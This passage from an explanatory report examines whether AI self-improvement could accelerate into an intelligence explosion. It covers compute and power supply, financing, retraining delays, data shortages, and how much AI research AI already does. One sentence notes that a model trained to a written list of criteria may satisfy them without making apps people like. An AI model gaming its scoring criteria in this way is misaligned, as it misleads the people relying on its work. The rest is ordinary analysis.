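They also estimated *r* from OpenAI's growth since late 2022. Each year, its compute spending grew about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of language models roughly tripled. With compute weighted at two thirds, research inputs grew slightly faster than efficiency, so the estimate of *r* is just under 1 before the adjustment for compute and about 0.3 after it.

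The adjustment depends on the assumption that spending reflects usefulness. This may not hold for the best AI researchers, who are scarce, because a company may be unable to hire more of them at the going wage. In response to Whitfill and Wu's work, one commentator guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would raise its output 1.5-fold and doubling its chips only 1.18-fold, even though it spends more on chips. Those guesses imply an *α* of about 0.29. The same central values of *r* would then fall only to between 0.85 and 1.35, a range that includes the threshold. If better software makes experiments cheaper as fast as it makes AI labour cheaper, *r* needs no reduction.

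Forethought also lowered its range for *r* to account for compute. It is more optimistic about the loop than Ho and Whitfill mostly because it started from a higher range.

### Trials that could settle it

Ho and Whitfill think that further analysis of existing data will not help much, because the data are poor and the models extrapolate far beyond them. They propose experiments instead. A company could give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much each group improves an algorithm. It could also check how often improvements found in small training runs still work in large ones. If they usually do, Davidson's smaller experiments are a substitute for compute. The most informative version needs a training run as large as those behind the best AI models, which only a few companies can afford.

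AI agents make budget trials much easier, since the same agent can attempt the same problem hundreds of times. *RSIGym* (2026) describes a test environment in which an AI researcher divides a fixed budget between producing data, training models and evaluating them. Any training still in progress stops when the budget runs out. The experimenter can change only the budget, as Ho and Whitfill's proposal requires. *TasteVal* (2026) tests how well an AI chooses experiments on a small budget of 40 hours on a single H100 chip, with a separate coding agent carrying them out. Choosing experiments well is one of the skills labour will need if it is to replace compute.

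*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports how AI coding agents used their compute in 312 runs. When the same agent worked on the same model, runs that used more of their compute budget tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.55 (1 would mean that ranking the runs by compute use and by score gave the same order). But the agents decided how much compute to use, so an agent may have used more because its search was already going well. All 95 runs that used less than a quarter of their budget still completed the full 40 experiments, using methods that needed less compute. Among runs that used more than three quarters, the correlation was only 0.12 and could have been due to chance, although comparing runs with such similar compute use would weaken it anyway.

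No company appears to have published a randomised trial of this kind with human researchers or with its largest models. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies for simpler information: the shares of research spending that go to staff, data, experiments and running AI for research. With several years of these figures, Whitfill and Wu could replace the assumed ratio of one third with actual ratios.

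## Chips, power and training time

Arguments about a software-only loop are based on a fixed stock of chips. In practice, companies keep adding chips, and AI might eventually help them do so faster. But a chip factory or a power line takes years to build, while a cycle of software improvement could take weeks.

### From chip factory to data centre

An AI chip begins in a fabrication plant, or fab, which prints circuits onto silicon wafers. A later step, called advanced packaging, joins the processor to stacks of fast memory. The finished chips go into servers in a data centre, which needs cooling and a great deal of electricity.

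Building a fab takes years, as Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) note in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*. Most of the other times in the table come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body. The newsletter article *The IEA Weighs in* lists the agency's figures for equipment, and Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* lists those for construction.

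| Stage | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| New fab | Years |
| Delivery of high-end memory | 1–2 years |
| Large data centre | 1–5 years |
| Delivery of transformers | 2–3 years |
| Delivery of gas turbines | 5 years |
| New transmission lines | 3–5 times as long as a data centre |

The IEA also counts advanced packaging among the bottlenecks that take years to relieve. Developers can work on several stages at once, so the total time is shorter than the sum of the stages, but a data centre cannot open until the slowest stage is finished.

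Supply has still grown quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months. In 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT, it grew about sixfold. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. The record for the largest single data centre has risen faster, doubling every seven months since August 2024.

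If the total stock of chips also grows 2.5-fold a year, or about 8% a month, new chips would add little to each cycle of a software loop that repeats monthly. If training runs continued to grow about fivefold a year, the largest run's share of the world's AI chips would double each year until it needed all of them, and after that it could grow only as fast as the supply.

In November 2026, the IEA found that advanced packaging, memory chips and power equipment were all scarce and expected the shortages to last for years, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). Planned data centres in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than the local grids can support, so developers will not complete all of them. But the capacity of the 93 large AI sites that the IEA tracks rose tenfold in two years, to 17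 gigawatts in September 2026, and should reach about 50 gigawatts when the sites are complete.

Electricity is likely to become a tighter limit. If computing capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, it will be almost 100 times larger in 2030 than in 2025. The IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) projects that AI data centres will use about three times as much electricity in 2030 as in 2025. For both to hold, computing per unit of electricity would have to improve more than thirtyfold in five years. Otherwise, either growth in capacity will slow well before 2030 or the IEA's projection is too low.

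Some developers try to avoid the wait for a grid connection by building their own gas-fired power plants. The IEA calculates that a reliable supply requires 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre uses. Gas turbines are also in short supply. Developers have proposed about 70 gigawatts of on-site capacity, of which only 5.6 gigawatts were under construction.

### The financing limit

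The largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, and the IEA expected 75% more in 2026. If that growth rate continued, they would invest about $6.6 trillion in 2030 alone. The IEA expects data-centre investment to total about $4 trillion through 2030, so its forecast implies much slower growth.

In June 2026, Epoch AI calculated that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then have to raise money from investors or draw on their reserves. The pace of construction therefore depends partly on how profitable investors expect AI to be, which can change much faster than a power line can be built. One fund of AI infrastructure companies had lost over 43% of its value in 2026 by the time the IEA published its November report.

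More capable AI could bring in more revenue, which companies could spend on more chips. This would relax the limit for any one company, but total spending on AI can't grow faster than the economy forever. Cunningham and colleagues call this running "out of GDP".

### Software gains that depend on larger computers

Slower growth in hardware might also slow progress in software. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency that Epoch AI had estimated for 2012 to 2023.

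The researchers started with a small modern language model and removed innovations from it one at a time. After each change, they measured how much more compute the model needed to predict text equally well. Most innovations saved less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate savings gave 21.7, but all the innovations together saved only a factor of 7.9 because their effects overlapped. Including published estimates for three improvements they did not test raised the total to about 76, which left a factor of about 290 unexplained.

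They then trained models of different sizes to see whether any of the savings grew with scale. Most did not, but the savings from the Transformer did. Nearly all of today's language models use this design, which replaced an older kind of network called an LSTM. A Transformer needed about 8 times less compute than an LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a better one. Extending the trend to the larger training runs of 2023 gives a factor of 352. A better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from also matters more in large runs, and reduces compute by a further factor of 3.7. All the other improvements together contribute a factor of only 2.6.

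These factors multiply to give the gain of about 3,360-fold. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the same inventions might have brought only a 20-fold gain for someone training a tiny model with 10¹⁶ operations. That would be less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, implies over ten years.

The figure of 352 is extrapolated from models with at most 29 million parameters to training runs many thousands of times larger. Researchers have also spent much less effort tuning large LSTMs than large Transformers, so the true gap could be smaller. The study stops at 2023, before advances such as reasoning models, whose gains might depend on scale differently.

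If the result is right, some apparent software progress is a by-product of growing hardware. The study's example is mixture of experts, a design that splits a model's work among specialised parts. If companies used this design in ever larger training runs, its advantage over an LSTM would grow by about 63% a year, while its advantage over an ordinary Transformer would stay at a factor of two. The 63% annual gain would come entirely from the larger runs, and it would stop if the runs stopped growing.

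This matters for the return to research, *r*, because researchers have estimated it from progress made while compute was growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite progress of 2.5-fold a year for the largest training runs and 1.5-fold for small ones. Using the lower rate would reduce an estimate of 1.5 for *r* to about 0.66. That is too pessimistic for a self-improvement loop that starts with today's large stock of chips, because it could use new inventions at large scale immediately. But it would no longer get the extra gains that come from making training runs even larger.

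An extreme version of the problem makes capability equal to

min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. If *T* is 10, improving *A* from 5 to 10 raises capability from 50 to 100. Improving it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing until the company gets more compute.

Cunningham and colleagues, who wrote down this equation, also raise an objection to it. Growth in compute may have led researchers to find algorithms that work best at large scale. They had little reason to look for methods that make the most of a fixed amount of compute, and AI companies might start looking for them if their supply of chips stopped growing. Economists call this *directed technical change*, meaning that inventors concentrate on whatever is currently most useful.

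One figure in the same paper fits this reply. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match OpenAI's GPT-2 by a factor of 700, or about 2.5-fold a year. Progress towards this fixed and now very modest goal was therefore about as fast as progress at the largest scale. This is an imperfect test because GPT-2 was much larger than the models in Gundlach's experiments. There is also some evidence against the reply. Many academics could afford only small models, so they had a strong reason to improve them, yet the known gains at the smallest scales are modest. Nobody knows how much a company with a million chips and abundant AI labour could improve small models.

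### What a compute slowdown would do to time horizons

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how slower growth in compute would affect models' time horizons, the length of the tasks they can complete. It assumes that finding new algorithms depends only on compute for experiments, not on the number of researchers. Compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so under this assumption the growth rate of horizons must be proportional to that of compute. If compute grew half as fast, horizons that used to double every seven months would double every 14.

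They applied the model to OpenAI's 2025 spending forecasts, which implied that its compute would grow more slowly from about 2028. The table shows when AI models would complete tasks that take a person a month.

| Success rate | Effect of the slowdown |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2033 instead of 2029 |
| 80% | Seven years later than the earlier trend implied |

The slowdown delays a given task length at 80% reliability more than at 50%, because models reach it later at 80% and more of the progress happens after the slowdown. If each doubling of task length takes an extra seven months, a milestone four doublings away slips by 28 months and one eight doublings away slips by 56.

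The model assumes that a software-only loop is impossible, so its forecast is not evidence against one. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference, since halving compute growth alone would then cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The forecast is more sensitive to how horizons depend on training compute. Whitfill and colleagues tested this relationship in two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each of which uses the same algorithms at different sizes. Horizons rose steadily with compute but levelled off slightly for the largest models. Accounting for the levelling off lengthened the delay for week-long tasks from two years to seven.

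In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's researchers had expected a milder effect. They thought that limits on compute would somewhat slow the growth of time horizons, but that companies would partly compensate by investing more in algorithms.

### Training as a delay

Even with plenty of chips, a new model cannot help with research until it has had enough training to be useful. This makes training a serial delay, because any research that relies on the new model has to wait for it.

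Suppose a company has fully automated its research and must train each generation of models from scratch. For the first generation, research takes six months and the training run takes three. Each generation does research twice as fast as the last, so the research phases take 6 months, 3 months, 1.5 months and so on. Ten generations need only about 12 months of research. But if each training run still takes three months, they also need 30 months of training, for a total of about 42 months. After the first few generations, training takes up nearly all of the time.

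The company can finish sooner by shortening the runs. When its algorithms become twice as efficient, it can train an equally good model in half the time instead of a better model in the same time. If each run takes half as long as the last, ten runs take about six months. This requires extra research, because the doubling of efficiency that shortens each run doesn't also make the model better. If that adds a fifth to the research time, research and training take about 20 months in total, less than half as long as with fixed three-month runs.

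Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses the same reasoning. Its central estimate is that, without retraining, efficiency has to double about five times for the pace of research to double. Retraining raises this to six, because one more doubling is needed to halve the length of the training run. Acceleration then takes about 20% longer but does not stop. The effect is larger in more extreme scenarios, such as one where a single doubling of efficiency would otherwise double the pace and retraining raises the requirement to two.

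Forethought also built a simple spreadsheet model in which AI takes over research suddenly, while training runs are still long. The table shows how many months pass before efficiency becomes infinite in the model, a rough measure of how long the explosion would take.

| Doublings of efficiency needed to double the pace | Without retraining | With retraining, 30-day first run | With retraining, 100-day first run |
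|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

These delays are much longer than 20%. Forethought explains that the first calculation lets companies shorten their training runs gradually as research speeds up, so the runs are already short by the time AI does all the work. Part of the difference also arises because the spreadsheet uses only half the chips for research when it includes retraining, and all of them otherwise. But the spreadsheet keeps training the same model instead of starting again, so training strictly from scratch could take even longer.

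Forethought concludes that an explosion in less than ten months is unlikely if training runs still take about three months, as they did in 2025. It would be much more plausible if companies had already shortened them to a month, or if improvements that need no retraining brought large gains.

Shortening the runs may be harder than this analysis suggests. A training run consists of many updates that have to happen in order, which limits how much a company can speed it up by using more chips at once. A shorter run on the same chips also uses less computation, and some of the best algorithms lose part of their advantage at smaller scales. Matching the old model in half the time could therefore take more than one doubling of efficiency.

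### Three types of intelligence explosion

If software improvements alone are too weak or too slow, AI could also help produce more computing power. Davidson and colleagues distinguish three loops, which they expect AI to take over in the order shown.

| Loop | What AI does | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Finds better algorithms and data | About 3 months to train a model | 50% |
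| Chip technology | Designs better chips and manufacturing methods | Many months to make enough of the new chips | 65% |
| Chip production | Builds and runs more fabs, using robots | Years to build a fab | 80% |

A *software intelligence explosion* is driven by the first loop alone, an *AI-technology* explosion needs the first two loops, and a *full-stack* explosion needs all three. The percentages are judgements based on past returns to research, and they leave out obstacles such as regulation and war.

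Automation starts with software because AI companies do that work themselves and can test the results on their own computers. Chip design is also done largely on computers, but engineers pass much of their expertise to one another without writing it down, and new manufacturing methods need physical tests. Automating the whole supply chain, from mines to finished chips, would require capable robots, which have developed more slowly.

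A better chip design increases total computing capacity gradually. Factories can start printing it within weeks, but at first most of the stock is still old chips. Davidson and colleagues estimate that, at recent growth rates, it takes about a year to make as many new chips as already exist. If AI designs a chip that is twice as fast as the current one, then after a year half of all chips will be the new design, and total computing capacity will be only 50% higher than it would have been with the old design.

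The production loop is the slowest, but it has the best chance of accelerating because it depends less on new ideas. If robots can build fabs, power plants and more robots, twice as many robots can build about twice as many of each. Any improvement in the robots makes growth even faster. Scarce raw materials could weaken the loop, although innovation has more than made up for such shortages in the past.

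Davidson and colleagues also estimate how far each loop could go before reaching physical limits. Better software could raise effective computing power by a factor of about 10¹³, better chips by a further 10⁶ and more chips by another 10⁵, without using energy collected in space. These figures are very rough, but they suggest that hardware could keep AI progress going long after software improvements had run out.

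AI might also shorten the delays, for example by finding faster ways to build a fab, but it would have less influence over whether people allow construction. In the United States, developers cancelled at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

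## Data and the pace of real-world feedback

What a model learns depends on the data it trains on, which includes text, worked examples and practice tasks. Much of this data already exists, and AI can produce more. The rest has to come from events in the world, which faster software does not speed up.

### Text, examples and practice tasks

Training starts with *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or parts of words and average about 0.8 English words each. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical recent collection, with about 10.6 trillion tokens of web pages, program code and mathematics. Some of the code came from other AI models.

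Developers then train the model on examples of people doing a task well. OpenAI, for instance, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model practises in an *environment*, a simulated task with automatic scoring. Training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely.

AI companies now spend billions of dollars a year on data from outside suppliers, according to *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer. They spend tens of billions on compute, though some of that, perhaps 20% by some guesses, goes towards making data.

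Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes between shortages in the quantity, quality and coverage of a company's data. For example, a company might have a million finished spreadsheets showing what a financial model looks like, but no record of anyone building one step by step. More finished spreadsheets would not fill this gap in coverage.

### How much human text is left

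In 2022, researchers at Epoch AI predicted that AI developers would use up all high-quality text by 2024. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) moved the date to between 2026 and 2032. Carefully filtered web pages had turned out to be at least as useful as books and scientific papers, which made the supply about five times larger. Developers could also train models on the same text several times with little harm, which multiplied the effective supply by another two to five. The new estimate of that effective supply was 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

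AI progress has continued past the first date and into the second period, but the shortage of text makes each increase in pretraining less worthwhile. Public web text grows by only about 3% a year, while the compute used for pretraining has grown about fourfold. Forethought thinks that limited text was already a drag on progress in 2025, but that reinforcement learning made up for it.

Developers are looking for text in less convenient places, including used books. *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* ("AI companies are bulk-buying used books"), a July 2026 article on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, reports single orders of 1,000 to a million books. The shortage is worse in some languages. Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026), and the Chinese government plans to build national AI datasets by 2028.

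Extra computation can also help models learn more from a fixed amount of text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on just 200 million tokens, with no limit on computation. The usual methods, rereading the text and enlarging the model, eventually made the results worse because the models overfitted, or learned the particular text too closely. Setting a standard safeguard against overfitting to about 30 times its usual strength solved this problem. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models improved the results further. Kim and colleagues estimate that the usual methods would need 5.17 times as much text to do equally well.

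This makes up for a shortage of text by using more computation. That works well for a company whose supply of chips is growing quickly, but in a software-only loop, where the supply is fixed, the extra computation would have to come from other uses.

### Better algorithms or better data?

Estimates of the return to research rely on how fast algorithmic efficiency has grown. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that much of this growth came from better data rather than better algorithms. His main example is that Alibaba's Qwen3 models perform far better than Meta's earlier Llama 2 models, despite having nearly the same design and training method. Millidge attributes the difference almost entirely to Qwen3's training data, which is larger and much closer to the tasks that benchmarks measure.

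He also points to the money companies spend on doctors and other experts who write questions and model answers, and on near-perfect copies of websites where agents can practise. But he admits that he relies on experience in the field and presents little detailed evidence.

Epoch AI's study of 231 language models is compatible with both Millidge's view and the opposite one, that better algorithms make data go further, because its method cannot distinguish better use of data from better data. It attributes 16.8% of the improvement between an early network from 2012 and GPT-3 to better use of data, 2.1% to better use of a model's size, and the rest to larger models and datasets. Cunningham and colleagues cite the study as a reason to think that data will not become a bottleneck. Anson Ho, one of the study's lead authors, has since written in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*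 (2026) that the term "algorithmic progress" is "probably a bit of a misnomer".

Millidge proposed training old and new designs on old and new data, with the same compute, to see where the gains come from. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports a very similar experiment. The researchers took one public training recipe and one public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on the combinations. They compared how much compute each combination needed to reach the same score on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and newer recipes by a factor of 3.7.

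If the savings were fully separate, the factors of 12 and 3.7 would multiply to 44. Using the newest data and the newest recipe together saved only about 1.57-fold a year, or 15-fold over the six years, so the two factors cannot be treated as separate contributions to the total. The largest runs in the experiment also used only 10¹⁹ operations, about ten million times fewer than the largest AI training runs. Small models have little capacity to waste on poor text, so they probably gain more from careful data selection than large models do. Many improvements to model design matter mainly because they make very large runs possible, and an experiment on small models cannot measure that benefit.

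Still, this is better evidence than a comparison of two commercial models, and it supports Millidge for small-scale pretraining. If it also holds for large models, part of the past progress came from a source that will run out, since most of the newer collections were better selections from the same web pages. But AI could also speed up the selection of data. An automated researcher could try thousands of filters and keep whichever produced the best small models.

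### How a model makes its own data

Where a computer can check answers, a model can produce its own training data by repeating four steps:

1. *Generate.* The model makes many attempts at each of a large set of problems. It can also write new problems.
2. *Verify.* A program checks each attempt, for example by running the code or checking every line of a formal proof.
3. *Keep.* The developer discards the failures and keeps the correct solutions.
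4. *Train.* The model trains on these solutions, and the cycle starts again with harder problems.

The method works because checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. Suppose a model solves a kind of problem one time in ten. If it makes 16 attempts at each problem, it will solve about 81% of them at least once. By checking the attempts, the developer can collect these correct solutions even though most of the model's answers are wrong. After training on these solutions, the model succeeds more often and can move on to problems it could hardly ever solve before.

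The model does need to succeed occasionally. If only one attempt in 10,000 succeeded, the same 16 attempts at each problem would produce a correct solution to about one problem in 600, and nearly all the computation would be wasted. Millidge thinks this is partly why reinforcement learning started to work well for language models only recently, once they were good enough to get some answers right.

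The first major success was in games. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in about four hours by playing against itself, which was possible because the rules determine who has won.

Without a check, the cycle can make a model worse. Errors build up, rare cases disappear, and the output drifts towards a bland average. Researchers call this *model collapse*, and Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated it in *Nature* in 2024. It could also affect ordinary pretraining. The AI Downside's *Model Collapse* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center finding that over a third of web pages published since ChatGPT's launch show signs of AI authorship. But developers can filter web pages and mix in older human text.

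Developers can also base synthetic text on a source they trust. *It's All Training* (2026) describes models trained entirely on AI-generated text based on 50,000 Wikipedia articles. They got the best scores for factual accuracy among models of their size, using 10 to 140 times fewer training tokens. One of them declined to answer 67% of questions about subjects outside those articles, compared with 7% for a similar model trained on web pages. It is good that the model declined when it lacked the facts, but the result also suggests that rewriting a source many times teaches a model that source more thoroughly without adding many new facts.

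### Feedback that takes months or years

Many useful skills have no quick check. The table gives one example of each difficulty, with a computer-checked proof for comparison.

| Feedback | Example | Rough time per trial |
|---|---|---|
| Quick and automatic | Checking a formal proof | Seconds |
| Expensive | Testing a new training method at full size | Three months |
| Slow | Running a company successfully for the long term | Decades |
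| No agreed score | Judging whether an app is pleasant to use | Minutes |

A computer that makes one check a second can make over 31 million in a year, while a company that runs full-size training tests one at a time, each taking about three months, gets four results. With enough money, the company could run several tests at once, but this would not make slow outcomes arrive sooner. An AI that observed a thousand new companies for ten years would get a thousand results, but only at the end of the ten years. Testing a better strategy based on those results would take another ten years.

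With the app, by contrast, trials are quick but people disagree about the result. A developer can train a model to satisfy a written list of criteria, but the model may learn to do so without making apps that people like.

Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, expects such delays to add several years to an intelligence explosion. He told Transformer that much of the necessary data does not exist yet, because it is in people's heads or depends on studies nobody has done. He thinks that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and described their work aloud, it would take months to collect enough recordings to begin, and the first attempt to learn from them would fail.

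People who build environments also report delays. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds environments for several leading AI companies. One of its projects trains models to resist hidden malicious instructions. This requires experts in attacking AI systems, and there are very few of them. McIntyre warns that companies that go too fast will "just produce slop".

### Learning from fewer examples

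AI would need less of this data if it learned as efficiently as people do. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day will have come across about 220 million words by the age of 20. Mellum2's 10.6 trillion tokens are about 8.5 trillion words, or nearly 40,000 times as many.

The comparison is imperfect because people also learn from seeing and touching things and start with brains shaped by evolution, while models learn about far more subjects than any person does. But the gap is also large for single skills. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice, while Waymo's self-driving cars needed many orders of magnitude more. The fivefold saving that Kim and colleagues found is small next to this gap. Models already learn more efficiently from material they are given during a task than they do in training, although this kind of learning still has serious weaknesses.

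Forethought expects AI to become able to learn a job from roughly as much experience as a person needs during an intelligence explosion. AI researchers would have a strong reason to work on this, and human learning proves that it is possible. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, AI would have over 300 years of experience to learn from.

Forethought argues that learning methods transfer much better than the skills they produce, in response to the objection that a method developed on computer tasks might fail in the physical world. A program trained on chess cannot play Go, but AlphaZero's training method worked for both games. The Transformer, which researchers developed for text, also works for images, sound and controlling robots.

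This is a good reason to expect some transfer, but these methods still needed a great deal of data in each new area. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suspects that AI will need enormous numbers of expert demonstrations in every field. Better sample efficiency would let AI learn more from a ten-year trial, but the trial would still take ten years.

### Whether data could stop an acceleration

Forethought thinks a shortage of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research, since there is much less data on skills such as research judgement than on coding. It doubts that a shortage would stop self-improvement once AI could do the research. Software progress means getting the same capability from less compute and less data, so self-improvement does not depend on an ever-growing supply of data.

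It does expect two slowdowns. The first is in improving data. Developers now do this by collecting the best work that people have done, but above human level, AI will have to create better examples itself, perhaps by thinking about each one for longer. The second slowdown comes from AI's own inventions. Current models are good at working with the Transformer because people have written many tutorials, discussions and programs about it. If AI invents a replacement, none of this material will exist for the new design, and AI may be worse at working with it than with the Transformer.

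Forethought argues that these handicaps lengthen every step but don't change whether each step is shorter than the last. In the accelerating example from the Jones model, successive efficiency doublings take 12, 10.4 and 9.1 months. If each took 50% longer, they would take 18, 15.7 and 13.6 months, and progress would still accelerate. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of the explosion.

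The argument depends on the handicap staying the same. If good data became harder to make as AI moved further beyond human level, the delay would grow with each step. In this example, a delay that grew by about 15% per doubling would cancel the acceleration. Nobody has measured how the difficulty changes above human level, except in areas such as games and mathematics, where checking results is unusually easy.

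### Narrow and broad capabilities

AI progress might therefore speed up in some areas and not in others. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow* capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from *broad* ones, which help it do useful work across the economy. Only the narrow capabilities contribute to further self-improvement.

Suppose that a 1% improvement in algorithms always makes AI 1% better at AI research. The same improvement at first makes AI 0.5% better at managing a hospital, but later only 0.1% better, because there is too little data on what good managers do. The feedback loop in AI research stays just as strong, so algorithms could keep improving faster and faster without a similar acceleration in the wider economy.

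Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration in narrow capabilities is the more likely of the two in the near term. They expect it to be strongest where a computer can check the results, as in software, games and mathematics.

Mathematics in 2026 fits this prediction. Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, argues in a guest post on Noahpinion that AI already has "narrow superintelligence" in games and is reaching it in the most formal parts of mathematics. AI systems have disproved major conjectures by finding counterexamples, and OpenAI has reported an AI-generated proof resolving the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. Models remain much worse at operating a computer by looking at the screen. These results show how far AI can get where answers are easy to check, but not whether progress elsewhere will stay slower.

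The same division exists within AI research. AI should help more with speeding up finished models, which a company can measure quickly, than with new designs, which may need a large training run to test. Cunningham and colleagues add that a narrow acceleration could become a broad one if AI discovered a much more efficient way to learn, the same discovery Forethought is counting on.

### Data from deployment

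Companies can also get data by putting AI to work. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which every task produces data as a by-product. The more data a task has produced, including while people were doing it, the better AI gets at it, and firms hand the task to AI once that is cheaper than employing people.

How far automation goes depends partly on how easily one task can replace another. If the economy needs some of everything, people keep doing the tasks with little data, which produces more data, and AI eventually takes over nearly all tasks. If tasks can easily replace one another, and data keeps bringing large enough gains, firms may concentrate on the tasks AI is already good at. The other tasks then produce little data, and people may go on doing them indefinitely. Automation can still become complete if data from one task helps with others and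 these links connect all the tasks, directly or through other tasks.

The links between tasks also affect the order in which they are automated. A closely linked group can be automated quickly because each task produces data that helps automate the others, while automation in the rest of the economy is delayed until useful data reaches it. If software and mathematics formed such a group, the result would look much like an acceleration limited to those fields.

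Even when automation is eventually complete, the last part is slow. If the stock of machines doesn't grow, the share of tasks that people do falls as a power of time. For example, it might halve each time the elapsed time doubles, from 40% after five years to 20% after ten, 10% after 20 and 5% after 40. AI could do the remaining tasks, but people would do them more cheaply. When Farboodi and colleagues let the stock of machines grow as well, economic growth becomes explosive.

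Forethought is far more optimistic about speed, guessing that in competitive industries AI would learn to do most work within a year of an intelligence explosion. It recognises that many firms refuse to let AI companies train on their data because it gives them an advantage over competitors. But it expects them to accept exclusive deals, in which the AI that learns from a firm's data works only for that firm, although AI would then learn more slowly than if firms pooled their data.

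The two views differ largely because Farboodi and colleagues assume a fixed relationship between data and AI's productivity, while Forethought expects AI to discover how to learn much more from the same data. Without that discovery, AI could learn many jobs only as fast as people and machines produced examples of them.

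## The research work people still do

AI is learning to do AI research, and how fast it can improve itself depends partly on how much of that research still needs people. By late 2026, AI wrote most of the code at Anthropic and could run and interpret many experiments at OpenAI, but people still chose nearly all the research questions.

### What AI does at each step

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published measurements of their own research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* covers work up to May 2026. OpenAI published *Research acceleration* in September 2026 and *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* in November. The table also uses figures from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026), an account of the November report. OpenAI's percentages are estimates of how often agents completed a task without help.

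| Step | What AI did by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Choosing a question | High-level planning made up a minimal share of agents' output at OpenAI |
| Designing experiments | On set problems, the best model outdid human experts |
| Coding | Wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic adopted; at OpenAI, completed 43% of tasks on research infrastructure and 25% on software for running finished models |
| Running experiments | At OpenAI, completed 79% of tasks monitoring training runs and 35% of tasks launching them |
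| Interpreting results | At OpenAI, completed 58% of analysis tasks |
| Deciding what to scale up | People at OpenAI still made these decisions |

OpenAI's agents did badly at building training environments for models. They succeeded at 29% of these tasks, compared with 72% of technical questions, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

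Between March and October 2026, models' unaided success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Researchers may also have changed which tasks they hand over, so better models may not account for the whole rise.

People still supply most of the important ideas. OpenAI asked its researchers where the central ideas behind two recent models came from. The pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said an idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea for both models, according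 to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026).

Anthropic's 80% figure is compatible with people still playing a large role, because an engineer can direct and correct every change to a program without typing any of it.

### Why 15 minutes and four hours can both be right

By one estimate, the agents are much weaker. Naam calculated from OpenAI's data for January to July 2026 that agents completed research tasks unaided 80% of the time only when the tasks would take a person about 15 minutes. In November he updated this to 16 minutes, after allowing for ambiguous or impossible tasks, and added a figure of nine minutes for Google. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* points out that time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times longer.

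Part of that gap exists because METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes generally skilled programmers, and METR thought that an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster. The rest of the gap suggests that real research is harder for AI than benchmark tasks are.

The 16-minute figure also depends heavily on the 80% standard, since the same agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks. If they had the same chance of failing in every minute, 80% success at 16 minutes would mean only about 8% at three hours. The much higher actual rate suggests that failure depends less on a task's length than on the kind of work.

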